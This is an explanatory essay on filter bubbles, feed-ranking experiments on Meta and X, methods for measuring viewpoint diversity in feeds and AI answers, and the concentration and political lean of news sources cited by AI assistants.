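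To find out whether ranking changes opinions, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare their opinions with other users'. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics do this during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months, while the others kept the normal algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

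By Iyer's figures, like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the posts in Facebook's chronological feed, compared with 53.7% under the algorithm. The share from opposing sources was also lower, at 18.7% instead of 20.7%, because moderate sources had a larger share. The ratio of like-minded to opposing posts was about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds. This fits poorly with the filter-bubble theory, and with the hope that removing the algorithm will supply diverse viewpoints. In the chronological feed, the share of rude posts was lower by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher.

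People also spent much less time on both platforms, but Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how far apart people were on political issues, on *affective polarisation* (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own), or on political knowledge. Another experiment in the same project cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and didn't measurably change attitudes either.

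Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, said they didn't know why. In UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggest that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had been around for a long time, or that people have other sources of information. Iyer adds that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which may have influenced the posts those friends shared.

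Milli and colleagues point out that no experiment on a sample of users can capture how an algorithm may change what people write. If angry posts spread further, people may learn to write angry posts. The experiment changed some readers' feeds, but almost everyone who wrote for those readers still wrote for the algorithm. In Milli and colleagues' own Twitter study, people felt worse about the other side after reading tweets the algorithm had picked than after reading tweets from a chronological feed, though nobody knows how long the feeling lasts.

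Meta helped to run these studies of its own platforms, but it could reject research designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it couldn't censor the findings. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Meta's influence is a reason to want independent studies of other platforms, but it isn't much reason to doubt these results.

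### Switching the algorithm on

Everyone in the Meta experiment had already been using the algorithm. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study conducted without X's involvement, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

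Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed and about 3,800 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people told to switch feeds with people told to stay. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
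|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, calls changes of this size "small but meaningful",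 which seems right for an effect over seven weeks. It is unknown whether the effect grows or fades over several years.

The algorithm did not change which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties (affective polarisation), or how satisfied they were with their lives. The estimates for the first two were precise, so the algorithm probably had no large effect on either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are more rigid than opinions about current events. The shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

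To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of liberal posts barely differed, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The difference was much bigger for news organisations, which supplied only 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from entertainers and political activists instead, and its average post had almost five times as many likes.

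Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in X's chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm showed them more of the other side. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm tilted both groups' feeds the same way, whereas Pariser's filter bubble theory predicts that it would push the groups apart. Activists were a partial exception, since the algorithm gave the biggest boost to those on a user's own side.

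Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, may have had some influence, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever gets the most reactions, which in this case happened to be conservative content. If he is right, the same design could tilt a feed to the left in another country.

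### Why switching it off didn't undo the effect

Suppose the resident turns on "For you", and it shows her a post full of clever insults by a landlord activist. She finds it funny and follows him. A month later she switches back to the chronological feed, but she still sees his posts because that feed consists of posts from the accounts she follows.

The data fit this explanation. People whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in these people's *chronological* feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment.

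This could also explain Meta's results. By 2020 most people on Facebook had spent years with its algorithm, which had probably influenced which Pages they followed and which Groups they joined. A chronological feed kept those Pages and Groups. The Meta experiment therefore shows that switching the algorithm off for three months does little to people's attitudes, but it can't show that years of ranking had no effect. Experiments in which people left Facebook also fit this explanation, since leaving removes the followed accounts too. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

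Meta's algorithms may not have favoured one side as X's did, which could also explain the studies' different results. The Meta researchers also concentrated on polarisation and knowledge, whereas the changes on X were in opinions about current events. Affective polarisation didn't change on either company's platforms. The studies may not disagree at all, since both found that switching an algorithm off had little effect on attitudes.

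The explanation based on followed accounts has a weakness, because the X experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off with different people. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were a little older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. People who like to control what they see might both avoid the algorithm and react more strongly to it. A small sample doesn't explain the difference in results, because the group that tested switching off was three times as large as the other.

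If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for leaving viewpoint diversity to users. Turning off the algorithm would help a new user much more than someone who has spent five years following accounts it suggested. The default would matter more than the settings people find later, and a platform that wanted to undo the effect would have to help people review whom they follow.

### How far this applies to AI assistants

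Strong filter bubbles are rarer than Pariser feared, and much of the narrowing comes from people's own choices. Ranking can still shift what people see and, at least on X, what they think. But these studies examined feeds, browsing and lists of links, which differ from AI assistants in important ways.

On Google, people with different politics saw similar lists of results but opened different links. An assistant opens the links for them. This could reduce selective exposure, but only if the assistant includes the arguments they would have skipped. The resident can't skip the tenants' argument as easily when it is in the second sentence of the answer. She can still narrow the answer by asking "Why does rent control fail?" instead of "Does rent control work?", much as the wording of searches affected what Google showed.

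The effect on X probably lasted because of the accounts people followed, and an assistant has no such list. Its nearest equivalent is memory, since a stored fact such as the resident's two flats could keep influencing searches long after she has changed her other settings. But she could delete it in seconds, while reviewing several hundred followed accounts would take her an evening. The X experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

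Any tilt in an assistant's answers would probably also have a different cause. X's algorithm favoured posts that got many reactions. An assistant's answer depends more on its training, the pages its search returns, and which publishers it can use. Those are largely the same for everyone, so an assistant could easily give landlords and tenants the same one-sided answer.

Most filter-bubble studies would not detect an answer that gave every user the landlords' arguments and left out the tenants', because they measure differences between users. If Google had shown every participant the same page of landlords' arguments, the measured gap between Republicans and Democrats would have been zero. Many studies also score whole outlets by the politics of their audiences, though outlets with different politics can supply the same argument. To find out whether an answer included the tenants' case, researchers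 would have to score the answer itself.

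## How viewpoint diversity can be measured

Scoring an answer or a feed for viewpoint diversity takes six steps:

1. Choose the issues to test.
2. Define the viewpoints on each issue.
3. Label each article, post or sentence with the viewpoint it expresses.
4. Set a *target distribution*, the mix of viewpoints that would count as diverse.
5. Compute how far the output is from that target.
6. Set a pass mark.

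Only the computing is mathematics. Everything else takes judgement, and can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

### Issues, viewpoints and labels

An auditor who tests only famous national disputes will learn little about how an assistant handles a local one, such as a city's rent cap. A better sample would draw on questions that people ask or are about to vote on. It must also exclude questions with a well-supported answer, or the audit will reward false balance.

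Researchers can write the list of viewpoints themselves or take it from what people say. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns online discussions into news articles and sorts opinions into "Agree" and "Disagree". This is simple, but people who favour the mild cap would have to be put in one category or the other. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits what people wrote in real discussions into separate claims, then counts how many of them a model's answer includes. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual people's responses, without using categories.

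Viewpoints are hard to label correctly because a text can express them in many ways. Hardy and colleagues use sentiment as one clue, but Daffara and colleagues point out that a text with negative sentiment can still take a positive stance. An angry post about evictions may well support the rent cap, but a program that measured only anger would group it with angry posts from landlords who oppose it.

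### Three measures of spread

Suppose the resident's feed contains 20 articles about the rent cap. Sixteen (80%) oppose it, three (15%) support it and one (5%) favours the mild version. The recommender chose them from 1,000 available articles, of which 50% oppose the cap, 30% support it and 20% favour the mild version.

Let *k* be the number of viewpoints and *pᵢ* the share of viewpoint *i*. Three common formulas measure how evenly the shares are spread:

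- Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
- Gini index: G = Σ (2i − k − 1) pᵢ ÷ k, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest
- Herfindahl-Hirschman index: HHI = Σ pᵢ²

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how hard it is to guess the viewpoint of an article picked at random. It is zero if every article takes the same view. The *Gini index*, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when all views have equal shares and rises towards one as articles concentrate in a single view. Competition regulators use the *HHI* to measure how concentrated a market is. For the resident's feed, it is 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665, which is also the chance that two random draws from the feed have the same viewpoint.

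| | Entropy (higher is more even) | Gini (lower is more even) | HHI (lower is more even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's feed (80, 15, 5) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Available articles (50, 30, 20) | 1.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| An equal split | 1.58 | 0 | 0.33 |

All three formulas rank the feed last, as they should. But the scores don't depend on which viewpoint has which share, so a feed with 80% tenants' articles would score the same. All three also give their best score to an equal split, and people disagree about whether that is best.

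The scores also depend on how finely the auditor divides the viewpoints. Suppose eight of the sixteen opposing articles argue that a cap would reduce building, and the other eight argue that owners have the right to do as they like with their property. If the auditor counts these as two viewpoints instead of one, the feed's entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.68 bits, even though the articles are the same. A company that wanted a better score could ask the auditor to use a longer list of viewpoints.

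Many engineers use diversity measures that are even less related to viewpoints. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes *descriptive* diversity, which is variety of any kind, from *normative* diversity, which serves a democratic purpose. A standard measure of descriptive diversity is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a list. A feed with a football report and two articles by the same landlord, one about building and one about repairs, could score well on it even though one person wrote all the housing coverage.

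### Distance from a target

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares a feed with whatever target the auditor chooses. If Q is the feed's mix of viewpoints, P is the target and M is the average of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The result is 0 bits if the mixes are identical and 1 bit if they share no viewpoints. Averaging the mixes of the resident's feed and the available articles gives 65%, 22.5% and 12.5%, which has an entropy of 1.263 bits. The feed's own entropy is 0.884 bits and that of the available articles is 1.485 bits, for an average of 1.185. The divergence is 1.263 − 1.185, or about 0.08 bits.

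With an equal split as the target, the same steps give 1.416 − 1.235, or about 0.18 bits. The feed is the same, but its distance from the target has more than doubled.

In *RADio*, a paper on measuring diversity in news feeds, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) describe three targets: *equal* for Helberger's deliberative model, *reflective* for her participatory model and *inverse* for her critical model. An inverse target gives the most space to the rarest viewpoints. A reflective target is proportional to the mix of viewpoints in the medium, but they also say that viewpoints under the participatory model should reflect society. These two standards give very different results for the rent cap, since half of the articles oppose it but only a quarter of the city's residents do.

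| Target | Oppose / support / mild version | Divergence of the feed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Available articles | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.08 |
| Equal split | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.18 |
| Views of the city's residents | 25 / 50 / 25 | 0.23 |
| Inverse of the available articles | 19 / 32 / 48 | 0.31 |

If a regulator set the pass mark at 0.1 bits, the feed would pass when compared with the available articles and fail when compared with any other target. The result depends on the target, which can't be derived from a formula.

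If a law left the choice to companies, most would probably pick the available articles as their target, because those are the easiest to count. This is also the weakest target, because the company partly controls which articles are available. If a recommender's first search returned only landlords' articles, a feed of only those articles would match the pool perfectly and score zero. Hardy and colleagues make the related point that many systems try to add diversity by reordering articles they have already retrieved, which can't supply a view that the retrieval step missed.

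A target based on public opinion has a different weakness, which is that surveys measure opinion imprecisely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the true distribution is generally uncertain, especially for small groups. A poll of 1,000 residents might be wrong by three percentage points in either direction. Feeds also vary by chance. If the recommender had drawn 20 articles at random from the pool, the feed would still typically be about 0.02 bits away from it.

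### RADio and its five metrics

Readers pay more attention to the top of a feed than to the bottom, but none of the formulas above account for this. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) weights each article by one divided by its rank, so the first article counts fully, the second counts half and the third a third. The share of each viewpoint is then the sum of its articles' weights divided by the sum of all the weights.

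Weighting articles by their position can change the result substantially. Suppose the resident's feed starts with the three articles in favour of the cap, followed by the one on the mild version and then the sixteen against. The opposing articles make up 80% of the list but only 42% of its weight. If the sixteen come first instead, they make up 94% of the weight. The divergence from the available articles is about 0.05 bits with the first order and 0.19 with the second, so the same 20 articles could pass or fail depending on their order. How steeply people's attention falls off surely varies between apps, and an auditor would want to check the weights against data on what users look at.

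RADio (2022) applies rank-weighted divergence to five metrics that Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed in 2020. The table shows what each metric compares and how RADio measured it on MSN News data.

| Metric | What it compares | How the test measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A user's feed with her reading history | Topics and reading difficulty |
| Fragmentation | One user's feed with other users' feeds | Which news stories appear |
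| Activation | Emotional strength of the feed with that of the available articles | A sentiment program's score, ignoring whether it is positive or negative |
| Representation | Viewpoints in the feed with those in the available articles | Which politicians and parties the articles mention |
| Alternative voices | Minority speakers in the feed with those in the available articles | People named who have no Wikipedia page |

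Fragmentation comes closest to measuring a filter bubble, while representation and alternative voices concern viewpoint diversity. The methods for measuring those two were crude. The representation measure relied on mentions, so it could not separate an article that attacks the mayor's rent cap from one that praises it. The alternative voices measure relied on whether a person has a Wikipedia page, and a tenant who fears eviction and a landlord with two flats probably both lack one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call their pipeline an imperfect approximation, and others could replace the labels and keep the mathematics.

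The mathematics is also limited because it treats all viewpoints as equally far apart. Replacing articles supporting the cap with articles supporting the mild version would change the score as much as replacing the same share with articles supporting the abolition of private landlords.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six ways of recommending news. Random selection scored as the most divergent on every metric. For representation it scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the others. Random picks should resemble the available articles on average, so this result is odd and may mean that scores on short lists contain a lot of noise. These figures are square roots of the divergence, which the researchers prefer because the root behaves like an ordinary distance. On that scale the resident's feed would score 0.28 against the available articles and 0.43 against an equal split. Two companies'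 scores can be compared directly only if both took the root or neither did.

A feed can also score well on one metric and poorly on another, so a company could truthfully advertise only the better score. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender whose designers first choose the mix they want. That choice determines the ideal Gini score, which needn't be zero. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) reports scores alongside such targets. One method of reordering articles hit the Gini target for political parties exactly, at 0.25, but reached only 0.55 on representation, where the target was 1. Another reached 0.73 on representation but left the Gini score almost unchanged at 0.85.

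The 2020 paper raises the question of how much diversity is "enough", which RADio does not settle. RADio's creators say they intend it to help developers evaluate their systems, not to serve as a threshold. A regulator who used it to set a pass mark would be going against their advice.

### Coverage and faithfulness in summaries

Because a summary is a single text, researchers count the points it makes instead of counting articles. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) uses two ratios much like the coverage and validity of viewpoints, but applies them to the key points in a summary of one side's case. Coverage is the share of key points in that side's articles that the summary includes. *Faithfulness* is the share of the summary's key points that come from those articles.

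Suppose the tenants' articles make five main points. A summary of their case includes two of them and adds one that no tenant made. Its coverage is 40% (two of five) and its faithfulness is 67% (two of three). An auditor could score the summary of the landlords' case the same way and compare the results, since a summary with 80% coverage of one side and 40% of the other is lopsided even if every sentence in it is true.

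Ri and colleagues tested whether reranking improves summaries. In this method, one model writes nine versions of a summary, another scores them, and the version with the highest score is kept. The researchers also used the scores to train the summary-writing model on pairs of better and worse summaries. People then checked which points the summaries included.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
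|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Best of nine | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Model trained on the scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Reranking helps, but not by much. Even the trained model included an average of only 1.7 key points and left out 2.5. Asking several copies of the model to debate, or one copy to criticise its own drafts, helped less. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so today's best assistants would probably do better. The published examples are also single long sentences, which leaves little room for five points.

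An earlier study, *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), tested how well 11 models could summarise each side of a mixture of left-leaning and right-leaning opinion pieces. All of them struggled to stay faithful to the side they were summarising. Still, six political science students rated summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o above human-written ones on all five aspects of perspective, including whether the summary captured a side's stance and its reasons. GPT-4o's summaries were about twice as long, which must have helped them capture the reasons. The models' choice of material also depended on an article's position in the input, its length and how emotional its language was, none of which has anything to do with the strength of its argument.

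Coverage doesn't measure how much space each group gets. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a fair summary as one that doesn't under-represent any group's perspectives, and measures the difference between the perspectives in the summary and those in the source. If 70 of 100 comments come from landlords and 30 from tenants, a summary with only one clause about tenants might cover both groups and still be unfair. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on social media posts, reviews and transcripts, and found low fairness in both the models' summaries and those written by people. Perfect fairness is therefore an unrealistic standard for an assistant. Because their definition compares a summary with its source, a fair summary of a one-sided set of articles will also be one-sided.

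### Covering the range of reasonable answers

*Overton pluralism* means that one answer covers the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The answer does not have to represent views in proportion to how many people hold them. For example, an answer that gives one sentence each to tenants, landlords and supporters of a mild rent cap is pluralistic in this sense even if hardly anyone supports the mild cap.

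Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions with a representative sample of 1,208 Americans. The method works roughly like this:

1. People write their own opinions on a question.
2. The researchers group people with similar opinions.
3. People rate, from 1 to 5, how well a model's answer represents their view.
4. A group counts as covered if its average rating reaches the pass mark of 4.
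5. The model's score is the share of groups it covers.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. This means most groups did not feel well represented by a typical answer. This is probably the best evidence so far that assistants omit views people hold, because it comes from asking those people directly.

The test's scores are hard to read as pass or fail for two reasons. First, they depend on where the pass mark is set. If four groups rated an answer about rent control 4.3, 3.9, 3.1 and 2.4, it would score 0.25, but lowering the mark to 3.8 would raise the score to 0.5. Second, a tenant may give an answer a low rating because it includes the landlords' view, even if it states her own view well. A score of 1 may therefore be impossible on bitter disputes. Because the test measures opinion, it also suits questions about values better than questions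 of fact.

Models can mention every topic in a dispute and still miss most of the opinions about it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written book reviews with human-written ones on the aspects of a book they discussed and the perspectives formed by combining opinions on those aspects. All the models covered far fewer of the human perspectives than of the aspects. Similarly, an auditor who counted topics would call an answer about rent control diverse if it mentioned construction, evictions and repairs, even if it gave only the landlords' side on each.

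### Whether labels and AI judges can be trusted

Much of this research uses the simplest labels, "left" and "right". They would work badly for the rent cap. A left-wing economist may oppose it because it reduces building, while a conservative pensioner who rents her flat may support it. Lodgers without a contract belong to neither side. A feed with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles could leave out the lodgers and the mild cap.

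Having people read the articles would avoid this problem, but people also disagree about which points are key. When Ri and colleagues had pairs of people pick out the key points in the same source documents, the two people's choices overlapped by about 67%, compared with 24% for random choices. People agree only partly with each other, so a program can't be expected to agree with them more than that.

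Human reading is also slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models do the scoring. The results depend a lot on the task. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automatic version of their test whose rankings correlated with people's at 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They recommend it as a practical proxy, but not as a replacement for human assessment. Deas and McKeown had much less success with older automatic measures of stance, subject and intensity, which were practically useless because their correlations with human ratings ranged only from −0.10 to 0.09.

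A judge's ratings can track the correct scores well overall and still be unreliable for choosing between two answers. Ri and colleagues made 370 pairs of articles and summaries for which they knew the correct scores. A language model's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those scores, the highest of any method tested. But when the model compared two summaries of the same article, it picked the more faithful one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This may be partly because a judge using a five-point scale often gives both summaries the same score. AlignScore, a smaller program built to check consistency with a source, picked correctly 77% of the time. An auditor comparing two assistants' answers to the same question needs a judge that is accurate in this kind of direct comparison.

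Judges also make systematic mistakes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. Take the sentence "Rent control does protect some tenants, but it isn't worth the homes we would lose." A judge that counted this as one argument for rent control and one against would rate a landlord's article against rent control as balanced. Some measures may also be politically biased. In Deas and McKeown's tests, two automatic measures of coverage gave higher scores to summaries of left-wing views for most models, while two measures of faithfulness gave higher scores to summaries of right-wing views. The researchers suspect bias in the measures, though the summaries may really have differed in that way.

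In Vlahos and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the four judges gave the same rating on a five-point scale for only 24% of articles. Their ratings were within a point of each other in 88% of cases, and they rarely disagreed about whether an article was biased for or against its subject. This makes such judges more useful for comparing sources than for passing or failing one. However, nobody has checked their ratings against human ones, so their agreement could reflect shared mistakes.

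### How companies could game a score

Once a score affects fines or sales, companies will train their models to improve it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to cover a wider range of views and tests them on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 60 questions, using an AI judge. Users benefit if such training broadens answers on every subject. But a model could also learn to write answers the judge scores highly without covering more views, or to be broad only on questions that resemble the test.

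A company could raise its coverage score by adding a vague clause for each view, such as "others worry about fairness", which a lenient judge might count as the tenants' case. It could also give the tenants a weak argument and the landlords a good one. In a feed, it could move one mild article to the top to exploit the rank weighting.

Ri and colleagues took the sensible precaution of using one model to select the best summaries and another to score them, then having people check the results. An auditor should go further and keep some of the questions and at least one of the judges secret until the test is over. Secrecy makes the work harder for others to check, so the auditor should publish everything afterwards and use new questions next time.

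### What an auditor could defend today

*AutoJourn* notes that there is no established benchmark for summaries that preserve several stances. An auditor therefore has no standard test to run, but could still defend some findings.

The most defensible finding is that an assistant omits a specific argument. For example, an auditor might ask two assistants 100 questions each about local housing votes and find that Assistant A left out the tenants' main argument in 70 answers and Assistant B in 20. Anyone can check this by reading the answers. Because answers vary by chance, the auditor should ask each question several times and report a margin of error. With 100 answers, a true omission rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 40% to 60%, but the gap between 70 and 20 is far too large to be due to chance.

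Ideally, the people concerned would judge whether an answer states their view fairly. For example, tenants, landlords and lodgers could each rate a few hundred answers, and several AI judges from different companies could then score the rest. Before relying on these judges, the auditor should compare their scores with the human ratings, separately for each side. If a judge is lenient towards landlords' arguments and strict with tenants', a good average across both sides will hide the bias.

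Averages can hide problems with the assistants too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that attributed each group's views to the other would still match the overall average. Similarly, an assistant that gave landlords only landlords' arguments and tenants only tenants' arguments would look balanced overall. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes. An auditor should therefore ask each question as a neutral user, as a landlord and as a tenant, and report the results separately.

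Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* offers simplified code for computing the five metrics for feeds, so the calculation is no longer an obstacle. The auditor should report the divergence from several targets and say who might prefer each one. A feed that is far from the available articles, from an equal split and from public opinion is narrow by almost anyone's standard. If it is far from only one of them, whether it counts as narrow depends on the choice of target, which the public or its representatives should make.

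A single diversity score with a legal pass mark would be much harder to defend, because a company fined for scoring 0.12 bits when the limit was 0.10 could reasonably reply that it would have passed with a different list of viewpoints, a different judge or a different target.

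## Which news sources AI assistants cite

Many large audits of AI answers have measured source diversity because counting the outlets an assistant links to is much easier than judging whether it states each side's case fairly. A count shows which outlets an answer could have drawn the tenants' argument from, but not whether the answer left that argument out.

### Fewer outlets than readers visit

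*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares how often five AI systems cite news sites with how many visits those sites get. The visit figures are estimates, and the citation counts come from the search-marketing company Ahrefs and cover answers to common search questions. For each country, Carragher and Carley calculated the HHI, a measure of market concentration, for both citations and visits, then divided the citation HHI by the visit HHI.

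Suppose three newspapers serve the resident's region, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the visits. The HHI of the visits is 0.38. If an assistant gives the newspapers 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the HHI of the citations is 0.54, so they are 1.42 times as concentrated as the visits. The table gives the median ratio across countries.

| System | By outlet | By owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated (by outlet) |
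|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems don't simply favour the biggest site. The ratios also tended to be higher where many owners share the traffic, so countries with a varied press could lose the most.

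Carragher and Carley treat these results as hypotheses to test with data collected over time. Ahrefs's questions are mostly in English, so they are a poor guide to what people ask in countries such as Portugal. AI systems also cite few sources, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable. The figures by owner are less reliable than those by outlet, because only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites had a known owner.

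Two other studies seem to point the other way, though they looked at websites of every kind, while Carragher and Carley looked only at news. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top 100 ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared results for 14,212 queries, found a shift away from popular and institutional sites and towards sites that Google owns.

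An assistant can also cite an obscure site in every answer and still cite the same few sites repeatedly. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found roughly this pattern when they asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The tools cited a fairly small set of sites often and a very large number of others rarely.

### A merger compared with a search engine

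On 6 October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raises the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9%. They also consider a scenario in which all traffic from unpaid search results passes through Google's AI Overviews and readers' attention shifts to match the outlets the Overviews cite. In that case concentration would rise by 33.3% in the US and by 26.3% in the median country.

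The scenario assumes that outlets get more attention when AI assistants cite them more, which Carragher and Carley say they can't yet show. They quote an estimate that people click about one in twenty AI citations. If the resident reads a summary without clicking through, the newspaper it cites gains no visit, and each newspaper she would have found through ordinary search loses one. Traffic could therefore fall at all outlets without shifting towards the most-cited ones. The assumption is more reasonable if "attention" includes reading a summary based on an outlet's work, but then the figure describes influence rather than visits.

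The comparison is also between a merger that has happened and an extreme case that may never happen, so it doesn't show that AI Overviews have already done more harm than the merger. But it does show that a company's choice of sources could matter as much as a change of ownership, even though merger regulators examine only ownership changes.

Carragher and Carley want competition law to cover AI systems. Their proposal should appeal to people who oppose any government standard of balance, because an official can count owners without judging anyone's opinions. An order to cite outlets from a wider range of owners would be harder to defend, because a US court could easily treat it as interference with editorial judgement, much as the court in *Zhang v. Baidu* treated a demand for different search results.

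### The politics of the outlets

Yang's 366,087 citations came from real conversations in the spring of 2025 on a site where people compare AI search models. Of these citations, 9% pointed to news outlets. Yang measured each outlet's political leaning using data on who shared its links on Twitter, which covered more than 1.5 million users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter records. Scores ran from −1 (shared mainly by Democrats) to 1 (shared mainly by Republicans), and Yang called outlets below −0.33 left-leaning and those above 0.33 right-leaning.

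| Provider | Left-leaning share | Right-leaning share | Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | News outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% | 707 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% | 881 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% | 1,430 |

Most of the remaining citations went to centrist outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

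Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets are scarce in the data, but whether that amounts to bias depends partly on how outlets are labelled. The *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* all count as centre, while Know Your Meme, a site that explains internet jokes, and the Chinese portal Sina count as left-leaning. The lean would look bigger if the *New York Times* were moved to the left and smaller if Know Your Meme were dropped. The scores are based on who shares an outlet's links, so they can't show whether a particular article favours one side. Most of the questions also weren't political, and a left-leaning outlet's phone review tells readers little about political issues.

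Ratings of the outlets themselves avoid some of these problems. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that every engine it tested, including the traditional search engines, cited sources that leaned left on average. So the lean probably isn't just a result of using Twitter data, and it isn't unique to AI. But such ratings cover few sites. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only about a fifth of the sites that appeared in AI Overviews and ordinary search results.

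Citation shares also depend on which articles are available. An assistant that gave right-leaning outlets 1% of its citations would be filtering them out if they published 10% of the articles relevant to people's questions, but reflecting the supply if they published 1%. Yang could see which articles the systems cited, but not which available ones they didn't cite. Outlets with high reliability ratings received 90–96% of the news citations that Yang could rate. If raters mark right-leaning outlets down more often, a system that favors highly rated outlets will lean left even without a political aim. People who put accuracy first could accept that if the ratings are fair, but many conservatives dispute that they are.

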